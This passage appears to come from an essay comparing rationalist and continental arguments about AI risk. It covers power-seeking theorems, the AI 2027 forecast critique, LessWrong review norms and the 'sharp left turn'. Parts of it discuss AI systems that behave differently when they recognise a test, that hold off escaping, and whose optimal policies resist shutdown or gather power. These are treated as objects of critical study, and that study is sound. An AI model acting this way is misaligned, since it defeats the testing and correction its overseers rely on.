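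In *Mechanize Work's essay on Unfalsifiable Doom*, a line-by-line reply on LessWrong, S.K. argues that leading models can probably tell when they are being tested, and that a system that knows it cannot yet escape may not try. Barnett and colleagues expect developers to find and fix problems while AI is only moderately powerful, as they did between GPT-1 and GPT-5. If S.K. is right, the worst problems might not show up during that period. Experimenters can check whether a model behaves differently when it recognises a test, so this defence exposes an allegedly untestable theory to evidence.

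S.K. also restates the book's argument in a few sentences without the parables, and calls Yudkowsky's love of metaphors an unfortunate quirk that makes readers take the arguments less seriously. The summary answers the complaint that the book offers an extended metaphor instead of an argument, but it does not supply the evidence that Barnett and colleagues found missing.

The analogy with evolution is harder to remove, because Yudkowsky and Soares use it as backing for their central warrant. Barnett and colleagues object that natural selection can change only the genome, which contains none of what an animal learns during its life, while *gradient descent*, the standard method of training a neural network, adjusts every number in the network. They think a better comparison is a child raised in a culture that condemns lending money at interest, who will very probably come to condemn it too.

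A forum commenter replied that access to every number in a model does not amount to control over its goals. Engineers choose a measure of error and a rule for reducing it, and those instructions are short enough to fit into DNA. S.K. pointed out that cultures have also condemned extramarital sex, with less reliable results. The commenter's reply weakens the claim about fine control, but engineers also choose what a model learns from, and evolution had no equivalent of chosen training data. Critics who objected to argument by analogy are now defending an analogy themselves, so the disagreement is about which analogy fits.

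Another commenter called the dispute about alien drives a red herring, because a superintelligent human with selfish preferences would be dangerous too. That may be the stronger argument, but it is not quite the one Yudkowsky and Soares make.

### The machine inside the Chinese Room

Barnett and colleagues ask whether evidence supports the stories, while an interpretive reader is more likely to ask what a story assumes a machine is. Hui (2023) asks this about the Chinese Room in *ChatGPT, or the Eschatology of Machines*. In this thought experiment, published in 1980, the American philosopher John Searle imagines himself alone in a room while people slip messages in Chinese under the door. He knows no Chinese, but by following English instructions for handling the symbols, he produces replies that convince the people outside that he understands. Searle argues that a computer running a program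 does the same thing, and concludes that running a program is not enough for understanding.

Hui objects that the story "conceals the most annoying stereotype of computational machines" behind its logic, rather than looking for a gap between those steps. He argues that the story fits only a computer that works like an eighteenth-century mechanism. In a mechanical watch, each part moves the next, and the whole watch stops if one gear fails. Hui calls this linear causality. In the 1940s, Norbert Wiener and the other founders of cybernetics, the study of self-regulating systems, described machines that use feedback from their own results to adjust what they do next. According to Hui, today's AI is recursive in this sense and can improve by learning from noise and failure. One of his eighteenth-century examples, the Mechanical Turk, is an odd choice, since that chess-playing automaton was a hoax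 with a human player hidden inside.

One can test such a reading by replacing the old picture with the critic's preferred one and checking whether the conclusion still follows. If Searle's instructions described a present-day language model, he would have to multiply and add billions of numbers by hand to produce each word. If the model were also learning, he would follow further rules for changing the numbers after every mistake. The work would take far longer than a lifetime, but he could do every step without knowing any Chinese. Hui himself mentions that the mathematics of recursive functions is equivalent to the Turing machine, which works through simple steps one at a time. Searle could therefore carry out by hand the recursion that Hui accuses him of ignoring, and Searle's inference is no weaker than before.

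Hui's reading is stronger against the intuition that Searle relies on. Most readers agree that a man with a rulebook understands nothing of what he writes, but they may be less sure about a system that has adjusted billions of numbers in response to an enormous amount of human writing. Critics of Searle have long argued that the whole system might understand Chinese even if the man does not, and this is easier to take seriously when readers don't picture the machine as clockwork. Hui thinks people should ask how to live with machines instead of whether machines can think, so he is not trying to win that debate.

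### The optimizer as a corporation

In *Silicon Valley Is Turning Into Its Own Worst Fear*, the American science fiction writer Ted Chiang (2017) compares the runaway AI to a technology company. He begins with Elon Musk's version of the paperclip story, in which an AI told to pick strawberries destroys civilisation to cover the Earth in strawberry fields. Chiang sees the same behaviour in technology companies, which pursue growth single-mindedly and try to destroy their competitors. He used to find it strange that an AI could be so clever and yet never ask whether its plan was a good idea. Then he noticed that corporations also lack this insight, because the market does not reward the people in charge for using their own.

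This is a serious criticism of companies, but Chiang also draws a conclusion about AI. He accepts that the fears are probably sincere but says that this does not mean the threat is real. In his view, they reflect the character of the people who hold them.

*Maybe The Real Superintelligent AI Is Extremely Smart Computers* (2018), a reply by the psychiatrist Scott Alexander on Slate Star Codex, accepts the likeness between companies and superintelligent machines but rejects the conclusion drawn from it. Both could pursue a narrow goal while ignoring most of what people value. Alexander answers that stars resemble fusion power plants, yet nobody takes that as proof that fusion power is impossible. He adds that anyone can find such likenesses anywhere, and gives the example that physicists might believe in black holes because famous physicists suck up all the university funding.

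Some of Alexander's readers defended Chiang by saying that he was writing about capitalism and took no position on whether AI is dangerous. That defense holds for most of the essay, but not for his remark that the fears need not reflect a real threat, or his claim that people don't need to worry about Google's AI laboratory.

Chiang's one argument about AI itself is that "superintelligence" is so vague that one could just as well imagine a mathematician that spends all its time proving theorems. This is a fair challenge to the prediction, since a story about strawberries gives no reason to expect one goal over another. But the mathematician is a poor example of a harmless machine because, much like Bostrom's calculator of pi, it has a use for unlimited computing power.

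The comparison to a corporation might even support the worry, because a corporation is a real example of a powerful system that pursues a narrow measure of success although everyone inside it knows better. Barnett and colleagues use the same comparison to reassure, pointing out that Microsoft would be hard to shut down but cannot easily take over the world. In 2003, Bostrom had denied that corporations are superintelligences, arguing that they are too loosely integrated and do many things worse than a single person.

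The test that Searle's argument survived gives a different result in the case of Chiang's complaint that technologists cannot conceive of moderation as a virtue. Bostrom uses the example of a machine that keeps checking its 32 paperclips to argue that a machine would pursue its goal without limit instead of stopping when it has done enough. But he had to assume that the machine maximizes expected value. Similarly, his 2003 argument that a superintelligence would protect its top goal from change assumes a definite, explicitly represented top goal, and he noted that human beings may not have one. Nobody writes a top goal into a present-day language model. If training produces something more like the human mixture of competing drives, Bostrom's conclusion no longer follows from his premises and needs a new argument.

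## Formal models and what they show about real AI

The paperclip story does not show how many other goals would give a machine reasons to resist shutdown or gather resources. A mathematical model can answer such a question exactly, but only for the simplified world it describes. Applying the answer to real AI is a second argument, which needs its own warrant.

### Counting reward functions

*Optimal Policies Tend To Seek Power* (Turner, Smith and colleagues, 2019) proved the best-known result of this kind. In a small example, a machine can go left, to a single end state in which it is permanently off, or right, where it can choose among three other end states. If the rewards for the four end states are drawn independently from the same continuous distribution, each is equally likely to have the highest reward, so the best one lies to the right three times in four. With 99 end states on the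 right, it would lie there 99 times in 100. The machine usually goes right because most of the end states that could be best are there, not because it was given a fear of death or a desire for power.

The general setting is a *Markov decision process*, which has a finite list of states, the actions available in each, and the probability that each action leads from one state to another. A reward function assigns a number to every state. A policy is a rule for choosing actions, and an optimal policy yields as much reward as possible, usually with later rewards counting for less. Turner and colleagues keep the states, actions and probabilities fixed and ask which policies are optimal as the rewards vary.

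They define the power an agent has in state *s* as

POWER(*s*, γ) = ((1 − γ)/γ) × E[V\*(*s*, γ) − R(*s*)]

Here V\* is the total discounted reward that an optimal policy collects from *s* onwards, and R(*s*) is the reward for *s* itself, which the agent can no longer affect. E is the average over the reward functions the agent might have, γ is the discount rate, and the fraction turns the total into an average per step. If the rewards in the small example are uniform between 0 and 1, the off state has a power of 1/2, the average of one draw, and the position on the right has a power of 3/4, the average of the highest of three draws.

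The theorems do not require independent draws. Suppose the four rewards are 10, 3, 2 and 1, and the off state has the 10, so this machine gets the most reward by being off. There are 24 ways to assign those numbers to the four states, and only six of them give the off state the 10. Turner and colleagues call the full set of reassignments an *orbit*, and when they write that "most" reward functions favour keeping options open, they mean most members of each orbit. Strictly, the definition requires only that at least as many members favour the larger set of options as favour the smaller one.

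The larger set must also contain a copy of the smaller one once the states are relabelled, a condition that Turner and colleagues admit is hard to satisfy. They also prove a more widely applicable result, that agents maximizing average reward over an unlimited future tend to avoid any particular state they could never leave. In Pac-Man, for example, most reward functions make it optimal to avoid the ghosts, although few of them resemble the game's real score.

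In one of the paper's examples, the action that leads to more power is optimal only a third of the time, so none of this is true by definition.

### From the theorem to trained systems

Turner and colleagues are careful about the limits of their results, which cover optimal policies in finite environments where the agent can see the whole state. They note that most real tasks hide part of the state and that trained systems rarely act optimally. They write that they have not proved superintelligent AI would seek power, and that they do not yet understand when seeking power, in their sense, disempowers anyone else. But they conjecture that optimal policies tend to accumulate resources at the expense of other agents, and an argument for catastrophe needs something like that conjecture.

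Nobody in this debate disputes the theorem. Applying it to a real system requires assuming that the system's goals resemble an unbiased random draw from all the goals it could have had. The paper itself gives a reason to doubt this assumption, since designers usually try to specify a good reward function.

Thorstad (2026), in *Instrumental convergence and power-seeking*, develops that doubt. He first objects that the theorem concerns shutdown, while the catastrophe requires a machine to want so much power that humanity permanently loses its own. He says that money would help him with many of his goals, but he would not rob a bank even if he could get away with it, because he also values other people and the rule of law. An agent could also seek power in the paper's sense to save the whales.

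His cleverest objection is a thought experiment he calls Dreamland. In the small example, it replaces the off state with nine harmless states in which the machine counts sheep and can never return to work. There are now twelve end states, and the best one is on the left nine times in twelve. The reasoning that gave a three-in-four chance that the machine would resist shutdown now gives the same chance that it will choose to count sheep. If that prediction is right, designers can easily fix the problem by adding such states. More plausibly, a sophisticated machine would see that the nine states are much alike and value them alike. Then the number of states on each side is a poor guide to what it will do.

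Thorstad also denies that reassigning an agent's values shows how easily it could have had different ones. For example, he prefers helping an old lady across the street to robbing her. If the values he places on these two options were swapped, he would rob her, and if blackmail and murder were added to the options, most reassignments would make him a criminal. These hypothetical reassignments don't make him any more likely to hurt her, because his upbringing did not form his values by shuffling them.

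This is a good reply to the counting argument. Thorstad is less convincing when he suggests that capable systems will learn decent values from imperfect training. Part of his evidence is that GPT-4o answered no when asked whether it would infect everyone with tumours to cure cancer faster. A chatbot's answer to a hypothetical question is weak evidence of how an agent would behave over months of work towards a goal.

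Turner has since judged the work more harshly than Thorstad does. In *Many arguments for AI x-risk are wrong* (2024), he regrets having "misdirected thousands of hours" on power-seeking theorems. In a footnote he calls himself "kind of an expert on irrelevant counting arguments" and cites this paper and a later one that extended the result beyond optimal policies. He blames a mistaken picture of *reinforcement learning*, which trains a system by rewarding what it does. The agent in the theorem maximizes reward, but engineers use reward to control how strongly each experience changes the network, and the resulting network need not pursue reward at all.

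Turner borrows an example from the researchers Nora Belrose and Quintin Pope to show how badly counting possible functions can mislead. A network trained on a sample of four-digit addition problems learns to add, so it can solve new problems too. Yet almost all the functions that give the right answers on the sample give wrong answers elsewhere, so someone who only counted functions would expect the network to fail on new problems. That prediction is wrong because it treats all the functions as equally likely, when training strongly favours some over others.

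Turner disputed the idea that language models trained mostly to predict text, with light adjustment afterwards, would become schemers. He was not arguing that AI is safe. When a commenter described very long training that rewards outcomes in rich environments, he agreed that this could be a very bad idea, because people who train for agency may well get it. AI companies now rely much more on that sort of training, so his reassurance covers less of current practice than it did in 2024. The theorem still does not show that such training is dangerous, because the danger would come from what the training favours, which a count of reward functions does not measure.

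### The timelines model behind *AI 2027*

*AI 2027*, published by the AI Futures Project in April 2025, is a month-by-month story in which AI becomes superintelligent in 2027. Nearly a million people visited its website within weeks. One of its five research appendices describes a computer simulation that estimates when the first *superhuman coder* will arrive, meaning an AI that does an AI researcher's job 30 times as fast and 30 times as cheaply as a human. Unlike the theorem, the simulation directly models the real world, but its results are only as reliable as the forecasters' guesses.

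The simpler of its two methods extrapolates the *time horizon*, a measure from the evaluation group METR. An AI with an 80 percent time horizon of one hour succeeds 80 percent of the time on tasks that take a skilled human an hour. The forecasters started from a horizon of 15 minutes and assumed it was doubling every 4.5 months, with a range of 2.5 to 9. Each then chose the horizon that would mark a superhuman coder. Eli Lifland chose 10 years of work, and a co-author chose 1.5 months. They ran the program many times with values drawn at random around such guesses, and allowed for AI speeding up AI research.

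The forecasters also had to choose the shape of the growth curve. They gave about 40 percent probability to steady doubling and about 40 percent to a curve on which each doubling takes 10 percent less time than the last. On the accelerating curve, the first doubling takes 4.5 months, the next 4.05 and the next 3.645. The full series sums to 4.5 ÷ 0.1 = 45 months, so the horizon becomes infinite in under four years. The choice of target therefore matters much less on this curve. Before any allowance for faster research, raising the target from 1.5 months of work to 10 years adds about 28 months to the forecast if doubling is steady, but less than 8 if it accelerates.

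In June 2025, the blogger and computational physicist titotal published *A deep critique of AI 2027's bad timeline models*, a long examination of the appendix and its code. The critique reports that a Reddit user changed the starting horizon from 15 minutes to 15 nanoseconds, which is 60 billion times shorter. With this change, the most common arrival date was still mid-2026, although the median was 2035.

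The appendix gave several reasons to expect acceleration, but none was a reason to choose this curve over other accelerating ones. One was that companies now release models sooner after training them. titotal replied that this would make progress look faster than it was, because METR's graph uses release dates. titotal also fitted two accelerating curves to METR's 11 data points. Both fit the data about equally well, but by 2030 one gave an infinite horizon and the other a horizon of a few months.

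The forecasters preferred their second method, which starts from the date when AI will match the best humans on a set of machine learning tasks. The appendix presented a curve fitted to past scores on those tasks, but the simulation instead used dates the forecasters supplied themselves. titotal at first called this a falsehood, then found the dates in a table and apologised for the word. Members of the project had also shared a graph as a picture of their forecast, but it did not come from the model.

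Lifland had checked the critique for factual errors before it appeared. Replying for himself and his colleague Daniel Kokotajlo, he conceded the points about the graph and the release dates, promised to clarify the write-up, and awarded titotal $500. He maintained that superhuman coders by 2027 were "a serious possibility", the phrase that had divided Kent's colleagues, but he also gave numbers. His revised model, which went online shortly before the critique, had medians of 2029 and 2030 and still put the chance of a superhuman coder by the end of 2027 at roughly 25 to 40 percent. It treated the 10 percent shortening as uncertain but raised the chance that growth would accelerate at some point to about 90 percent. Lifland first wrote that the critique would not move the team's overall median significantly, but later edited his reply to say it might.

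The two sides could settle this much because they agreed on how to check a model. Both accepted that a model's description should match its code and that past data should matter, and anyone could rerun the program with different numbers. In *The practical value of flawed models*, a response that praises the critique, another blogger recalls setting the probability of accelerating growth to about zero because it looked suspicious.

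titotal and Lifland disagreed about how far a forecaster may rely on judgement where data run out. titotal wants a model either to have strong theoretical support or to match the past well. Lifland replied that some highly relevant factors have little data behind them, and that leaving them out would be worse than including them. *Analyzing a critique of the AI 2027 timeline forecasts* traces much of the dispute to this question and finds titotal too strict in several places.

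On the accelerating curve, for example, the horizon eventually grows from 1,000 years of work to 10,000 in about five weeks, and titotal asked what could possibly cause that. Lifland's intuition is that going from 100 years to 1,000 is much easier than going from one day to ten, but nobody has data on tasks that take a century or more.

One commenter suggested using the model to check that the story is compatible with reasonable assumptions, not to produce the forecast. This is a legitimate use of a model, but the check is very easy to pass. titotal drew six curves, each with a plausible excuse for ignoring inconvenient data, and the predicted arrival of the superhuman coder ranged from less than a year away to never. Passing a check that rival forecasts would also pass gives a forecast little support, and it could still come true by luck.

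### The meaningless equation

titotal worried that casual readers would see the graphs and assume that the forecast was rigorous. Eriksson (2012), in *The nonsense math effect*, tested a similar suspicion. He had moved from pure mathematics into social science and thought that his new colleagues were too easily impressed by equations.

Eriksson recruited 200 American adults with postgraduate degrees through Mechanical Turk, an online marketplace for small tasks, and offered them 50 cents each. They read the abstracts of two published papers, one on food-sharing among foragers and one on how a criminal record affects job seekers, and rated the quality of the research from 0 to 100. Half the participants, chosen at random, saw an extra sentence at the end of the first abstract, and the other half saw it at the end of the second. The sentence introduced a mathematical model with an equation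 that was adapted from a paper on reaction times and made no sense in either abstract.

| Field of degree | Participants | Average rating advantage of the abstract with the equation |
|---|---|---|
| Mathematics, science, technology | 69 | −1.3 |
| Medicine | 16 | 3.0 |
| Humanities, social science | 84 | 6.6 |
| Other, such as education | 31 | 13.9 |
| All | 200 | 4.7 |

The advantage was statistically significant for the humanities and social science group, for the "other" group and for the whole sample. People who had read more than 100 research reports were at least as impressed as those who had read between 10 and 100.

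The overall effect is modest, at 4.7 points with a standard deviation of 21, and the largest figure comes from only 31 people. Eriksson did not measure mathematical skill, so the scientists may have resisted the equation for some other reason. He also tested only one equation, on people judging short abstracts for very little money.

The experiment gives some reason to think that readers who can't check mathematics can give it undeserved credit, but it isn't evidence against meaningful equations. Turner and colleagues define their symbols and prove what they assert with them, although some critics compare the formulas of AI alignment research to the algebra of the French psychoanalyst Jacques Lacan. A reader who could follow the code for *AI 2027* thought less of the forecast after reading that code.

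### What a model leaves out

A reader trained on Heidegger would object much earlier. In "The Question Concerning Technology", Heidegger argues that modern physics first represents nature as a system of calculable forces and then designs experiments to test how nature behaves under that description. Anything that does not fit the description cannot appear in the results.

A Markov decision process represents the world as a list of states, wanting something as attaching a number to it, and power as the ability to collect high numbers. Other people can appear only as part of the environment. The reward function stays fixed, so the model cannot represent an agent that comes to want something else after talking to someone. The *AI 2027* simulation treats AI research as a quantity of progress, measured in months. titotal complained that it omits regulation, economic growth and the supply of data,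 which a modeller could add as variables. Adding variables would not answer the continental objection, which is to treating research as a quantity in the first place.

Modellers can reply that every description leaves something out, and that they at least have to write down what they keep. Thorstad could construct Dreamland because Turner and colleagues had stated exactly what they were counting, and the Reddit user could type in a new starting horizon. An essay on enframing also selects what is relevant, but it contains no number that a reader who distrusts the selection could change.

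This is a real advantage, though modellers do not always deliver it. The *AI 2027* appendix contained almost no equations, and titotal had to reconstruct the curve from a one-sentence description and the code. Even a fully explicit assumption can seem unimportant. The division of the world into states seemed so until Thorstad divided it differently and reversed the conclusion.

Critics who say that a model excludes something also need to show that including it would change the answer. Dreamland does show this. A Heideggerian who objects to treating desires as numbers could try to do the same, perhaps by arguing that an agent whose aims stay open to revision has no fixed reward function to maximize. If real AI systems were agents of this kind, the theorem would not apply to them.

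## Blog posts, shared vocabulary and labels of confidence

Most rationalist arguments about AI are LessWrong posts that contain no theorem or simulation. Writers usually leave much of their reasoning to earlier posts, which they link to, and to terms that regular readers already know.

### Links, votes and a late review

A LessWrong post can link to earlier work that an academic paper would usually summarise before adding to it. LessWrong's guide for new users compares this to a mathematics conference, where speakers assume that everyone knows calculus. The assumed reading starts with the Sequences, originally about 700 posts, though the site also offers an edited version of about 400 and a selection of 50. Moderators read every newcomer's first post or comment before it appears, and they are more likely to accept one that responds to existing arguments. A literature review imposes roughly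 the same duty, but here most of the literature is the site's own. Han complains that rationalist blogs form a closed circle, citing one another and interpreting the Sequences too piously.

After publication, readers upvote what they want to see more of, and votes from users with many upvotes of their own can count for more. Comments also have a separate vote for agreement, so a reader can upvote a good objection to something they believe. But voters don't have to explain their votes, and they tend to reward what they have managed to read. In *JargonBot Beta Test*, a member of the site's staff admits that the team is more likely to promote posts that are easy to read, and that understanding an important technical post well enough to recommend it can take five to ten hours.

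LessWrong's closest thing to refereeing is an annual review, held a year or more after posts are published, which the site describes as "kind of like our site's peer review process". Users nominate old posts, write reviews of them and vote. *Voting results for the 2024 Review* reports that people wrote 4,826 posts in 2024, and that 196 of them, about 4 percent, received at least one review and a positive vote total. Only 94 people wrote reviews.

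People who defend this system cite its speed and the fact that anyone can correct a post in public. The Alignment Forum opened in 2018, according to EA Forum's *AI Alignment Forum*. Its founders explained at the time that two decades earlier they might have invested in a conference or a journal, but they expected a forum to provide faster and more comprehensive peer review. Another group has since begun planning a journal. In *An alignment journal*, its founders agree that online publication is extremely rapid and that a few papers attract deep scrutiny, but they find the feedback "extremely uneven and illegible" and say that all but the most popular work often gets no deep expert review.

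### "Epistemic status"

Many posts open with a line headed "epistemic status". *Epistemic status*, an explainer on a neighbouring forum, borrows Urban Dictionary's definition of the term as a short disclaimer about how confident the writer is, how much reputation they would stake on the post and what tests its thesis has passed. A writer can easily supply only one of the three.

Raemon (2018), in *[Feature Idea] Epistemic Status*, proposed making the label a standard field with a few fixed choices: exploratory, my best guess or authoritative. In the discussion, a user called quanticle recounted the label's history. A blogger named muflax had tagged posts as strongly believed, partially believed or not believed. Gwern Branwen, another blogger, replaced these tags with a fixed list of probability words from American intelligence estimates, much like the table Kent had campaigned for. Scott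 Alexander then turned the label into free text, and his imitators used it for jokes. By 2018, quanticle ignored most of the labels. In a disagreement much like the one between Kent's poets and mathematicians, another user objected that fixed choices would lose nuance, and quanticle replied that this is "a cost to the writer, but a benefit to the reader".

The case for the label is that it lets people publish ideas they are still working out. Zuegel argues in *Epistemic statuses are lazy, and that is a good thing* that it allows writers to admit gaps without taking every objection as a personal attack. Raemon mentions the blogger Sarah Constantin, who had written more confidently than she felt and said she found it harder to think while checking whether each sentence sounded modest enough. A label lets such a writer state a hypothesis plainly and record the doubt separately. This also helps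 critics, because a plain claim is easier to attack than one hedged in every sentence.

But one label covers a whole post, even if the writer is sure of some steps and guessing at others. Carlsmith avoided this by giving each premise its own credence. The label is also lost when somebody else links to the post and builds on its conclusion, much as Kent's office feared that its tables would lose their caveats. A commenter on *Epistemic Effort* recommends replacing the label with a description of what you did. Unlike "fairly confident", "I read the three main papers and reran the code" gives readers something to check.

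### What "sharp left turn" stands for

In *A central AI alignment problem* (2022), Soares predicted that AI systems would at some point take a "sharp left turn", in which a system would begin to work extremely well in fields far from its training, such as physics or bioengineering, while the methods that had kept it obedient would fail. He expected this because many kinds of training teach the same lessons about how to think accurately, so capable systems become alike in that respect, but nothing similar pulls their goals towards the ones their developers want. A system with other goals would also have a reason to abandon any trained habit of accepting shutdown.

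About two months later, *Refining the Sharp Left Turn threat model, part 1* (Vika, Varma and colleagues, 2022) split the prediction into three claims, with two optional additions to the first.

| Claim | What it asserts | Main support offered |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | An AI's abilities extend to many fields its developers did not train it for | Intelligence has a common core; people reached the Moon without evolving for rocket engineering |
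| 1a (optional) | This happens in different fields at the same time | Gains from intelligence in different fields go together |
| 1b (optional) | It happens in a sudden jump | One missing skill may hold back many others until the system acquires it |
| 2 | Alignment methods that worked before now fail | Alignment has no similar core; people understand genetic fitness but do not pursue it |
| 3 | People cannot prevent or correct this | They notice too late, or notice but cannot find a remedy in time |

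Because two of the claims are optional, the prediction has four versions, and writers can use the term without saying which one they mean. AI Alignment Forum's *Sharp Left Turn*, a one-sentence glossary entry, includes only claims 1 and 2. It omits the inability to intervene, without which the turn might be a setback that engineers can repair. It also omits a sudden jump, although the word "sharp" suggests one.

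Specialists also lose track of what the term means. One of the four people who produced the breakdown wrote afterwards that the exercise had helped them understand the idea "better (or at all)". A later reviewer, whose review is also called *Sharp Left Turn*, was repeatedly surprised by people in the field who had read Soares's post but missed his account of *why* alignment would fail.

This history still supports publishing on a forum. Soares admitted that he was not very happy with the post, and he introduced the key prediction as "flatly summarizing my point instead of arguing for it". A referee would probably have sent it back, but on LessWrong it appeared at once and readers criticized it. One asked why an AI could not become a superb scientist well before it consistently pursued goals. Another pointed out that humans have been far more successful at reproducing than other apes, so evolution's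 training arguably worked. These readers could object to particular steps in the argument because Soares had published them.

This is a problem for someone who meets the term in a later post, where it may appear without the objections, the breakdown or Soares's disclaimer. If that reader follows the link, they will find a passing reference to "pebble sorters" and their Great War of 1957, which makes sense only to people who know Yudkowsky's parable about aliens who fight over the correct size for a heap of pebbles. A LessWrong introduction to the site's subculture warns newcomers that they will quite likely be "pretty lost" without background.

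### Lacan's algebra and Critch's boundaries

In 2026, the LessWrong user IanWS published *Agent Foundations Reminds Me of Continental Philosophy*. Agent foundations is the attempt to work out a mathematical theory of goal-seeking agents in general, including ones that do not yet exist. IanWS had recently begun this research, and it sometimes gave him the uncanny feeling of being back in class at college, where he had studied French thought.

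IanWS begins his comparison with Freud, who he thinks pushed psychology in the right direction but lacked evidence for his specific claims. Lacan built on Freud and structural linguistics, using terms such as the big Other and the little other, giving each a letter, and relating them with graphs and equations. IanWS grants that working through these is fun, like solving a puzzle, and that the symbols make the prose seem sophisticated. But he considers the result theory piled on theory that predicts little. He does praise Camus and Foucault, from the same tradition, for staying in touch with life and history.

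IanWS sees a similar danger in a series of posts by the AI researcher Andrew Critch, which he otherwise liked. Critch introduces "boundaries" through everyday cases, such as whether an employee keeps work separate from private life. Later he formally defines a boundary as an "approximate directed (dynamic) Markov blanket". IanWS acknowledges that other researchers also use Markov blankets to mark where an agent ends, but he worries that Critch has turned a metaphor into mathematics that is more precise than the loose idea behind it justifies.

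In the rest of the post, IanWS complains that people in the field often argue through a series of metaphors with no clear link to reality, a habit he blames partly on Yudkowsky's example. He thinks LessWrong makes this worse by hosting rough sketches alongside finished research, which readers struggle to tell apart. He calls the sharp left turn poorly specified, although some accounts of catastrophe depend on it. He describes the epistemic-status label as, in practice, a "permission slip" to say anything, provided the writer first admits to having no grounds for it.

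The comparison with Lacan is unfair to Critch in one respect. In the essay from which IanWS takes his examples, Lacan writes the signifier over the signified, as S/s, and sets this equal to s, which now stands for the statement. He gives S the value −1 and concludes that s is the square root of −1. The algebra is correct if the line between the letters means division, but it is hard to say what difference in speech another value of S, such as −2, would represent.

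A Markov blanket, by contrast, is a set of variables whose values, once known, leave nothing about the inside of a system that would help you predict the outside. For example, an employee's private life might be thought to affect the office only through her hours and her mood. If knowing about her divorce still helps you predict how the office runs once you know both, then hours and mood are not a Markov blanket. The formal claim can therefore turn out to be false. IanWS has a stronger case for doubting that it captures the original idea, because an employee too frightened to tell her colleagues anything would have a nearly perfect blanket, and few people would call that a healthy boundary.

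### The reply that he wanted it both ways

Commenters were sympathetic but found the argument loose. One said that IanWS left too many points without explanation or examples, and listed researchers in the field who write concisely and do not rely on metaphor. Another saw a tension in IanWS's complaints that the field has both too little rigour and too much. This commenter argued that continental philosophy is a suitable comparison for vague writing, but that analytic philosophy would be a better one for formalism with no connection to reality.

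The two complaints are compatible, since a writer can be exact about how symbols relate to one another and vague about what they refer to. Lacan's equation has both faults. But IanWS does not draw this distinction clearly, and he names no post whose writer used the label as a permission slip. His case against arguing by metaphor also relies largely on an analogy.

In his replies, IanWS said that he was not rejecting agent foundations. He wanted its researchers to state their assumptions, ideally as axioms, and cited the French philosopher Alain Badiou as a continental thinker who does start from explicit axioms, those of set theory. Badiou is an awkward example because the axioms of set theory, though clear, don't show whether a theory of politics built on them is correct.

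A defender of the field replied that nobody can experiment on a superintelligence before one exists, so researchers need theories that apply beyond present systems. Another commenter answered that present systems still provide evidence about which kinds of mind developers are heading towards. The most useful suggestion came from someone who had once lectured on agent foundations in Tokyo. This commenter reasoned that if the field's theories apply to any agent, they should apply to today's language models, and researchers could test whether ChatGPT actually follows one of its theories of rational choice. The commenter had seen little work of that kind beyond papers that put questions to the models. A finding that the mathematics doesn't help with real systems would also be worth having.

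### *Gestell*, cosmotechnics and the canon

Continental critics also use single terms to stand for several claims. Heidegger's *Gestell*, an ordinary German word for a frame or rack, is usually translated as "enframing". It stands for the claims that everything, including people, appears as a resource, that this way of seeing came before modern machines, and that it hides other ways of seeing. Hui's term *cosmotechnics* stands for the idea that technical activity joins a culture's picture of the cosmos to its moral order. Because those pictures differ between cultures, Hui denies that there is one universal technology with a single history. A critic who writes "under enframing" assumes Heidegger's claims, just as a blogger who writes "after the sharp left turn" assumes that there will be one.

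A citation of Heidegger, like a link to the Sequences, shows readers where to find the rest of the argument. The link is more convenient because the post is free and readers can object in the comments. But a blogger can rewrite a post, and scholars outside the community may never have examined it. Someone who doubts a critic's reading of Heidegger can compare translations and consult decades of commentary, much of it hostile. Editors, and often referees, will have read the critic's own book or article before publication, although at a small press or an art journal that may mean one sympathetic editor. Objections usually appear months or years later, in another publication that the critic's readers may not see.

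Outsiders can try to explain specialist terms in plain language. In Astral Codex Ten's *Book Review* of an introduction to Lacan, Scott Alexander describes "the Other" as, roughly, a blend of everyone whose approval a person seeks, and warns that he has a limited understanding of the subject. A Lacanian who disagrees can point out what this description leaves out. Some critics would refuse to translate the terms at all, because they think difficult prose does something that a paraphrase cannot.

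LessWrong has tried to automate translation with JargonBot, which uses a language model to draft definitions of unfamiliar terms. Once a post's author approves a definition, readers can see it by pointing at the term. This could tell a newcomer what "sharp left turn" means, but not why anyone should expect one. People can also use a phrase to show that they belong to a group. *We are confused about agency*, a post by someone deeply involved in agent foundations, describes its title as a "membership signal" that people also offer as an argument for delaying AI.

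In an earlier quarrel on LessWrong, a user described a moral principle as "a boundary concept (element of a deontological agent design)". A reader searched for the phrase in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, found nothing, asked what it referred to, and got a link to Critch's posts. The reader then questioned Critch's credibility, which other users disliked, and the discussion deteriorated. Another user later explained that an AI could have a rule against harming sentient beings without any duty to create more of them, and predicted that the quarrel would not have happened if the first user had put it that way. Readers can see what this plain version commits them to without knowing about Critch or Markov blankets.

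The sharp left turn holds up less well when restated plainly, because it becomes several predictions, some supported only by an analogy. Enframing is a mixed case. A historian could check in engineers' own papers whether they came to describe rivers mainly as sources of power. The further claim that this way of seeing hides all the others is much harder to check, and the German word, Gestell, makes it easy to accept both claims at once.

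## Genealogical argument and the charge of genetic fallacy

A history of how engineers came to see rivers mainly as sources of power is a genealogy if its purpose is to change what readers think of that view. Rationalists tend to suspect such arguments of the *genetic fallacy*, which is treating a belief's origin as if it settled whether the belief is true. Some genealogies commit it, but genealogists have several aims, and many are not trying to refute anything.

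### What a genealogy is for

A genealogy need not record real events. As Queloz (2022) explains in *Genealogy, Evaluation, and Engineering*, some genealogists work from archives, while others imagine a simplified early community and ask what would have led its members to invent, say, the concept of knowledge. Either way, they usually explain something people revere by something more ordinary, such as a need or a drive.

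In *On the Genealogy of Morality* (1887), Nietzsche traced Christian morality, with its praise of kindness and equality, to the resentment of slaves, the cruelty of creditors and the ambition of priests. He did not think these origins refuted it. In a passage that Queloz quotes, Nietzsche wrote that whatever the origins of moral values, "now that these forces are here, they can be used". He objected to Christian morality mainly for its effects, because he thought it held exceptional people back.

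Foucault turned Nietzsche's practice into a method in "Nietzsche, Genealogy, History" (1971). He argued that a genealogist should trace a thing's descent (*Herkunft*), which usually leads back to many unrelated ancestors, and its emergence (*Entstehung*), the struggle in which it took its present form. He rejected the search for an *Ursprung*, a single pure origin that contains the thing's essence.

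The debunking kind of genealogy is much older. Srinivasan's *Genealogy, Epistemology and Worldmaking* (2019) begins with the Greek poet Xenophanes, who remarked that if horses could draw, they would draw gods that looked like horses. The gods might still look human, but the Greeks would probably have believed this whether or not it was true. Srinivasan uses the term *alethic indifference* for cases like this, where there is no independent reason to think that the process behind a belief tends to produce true beliefs.

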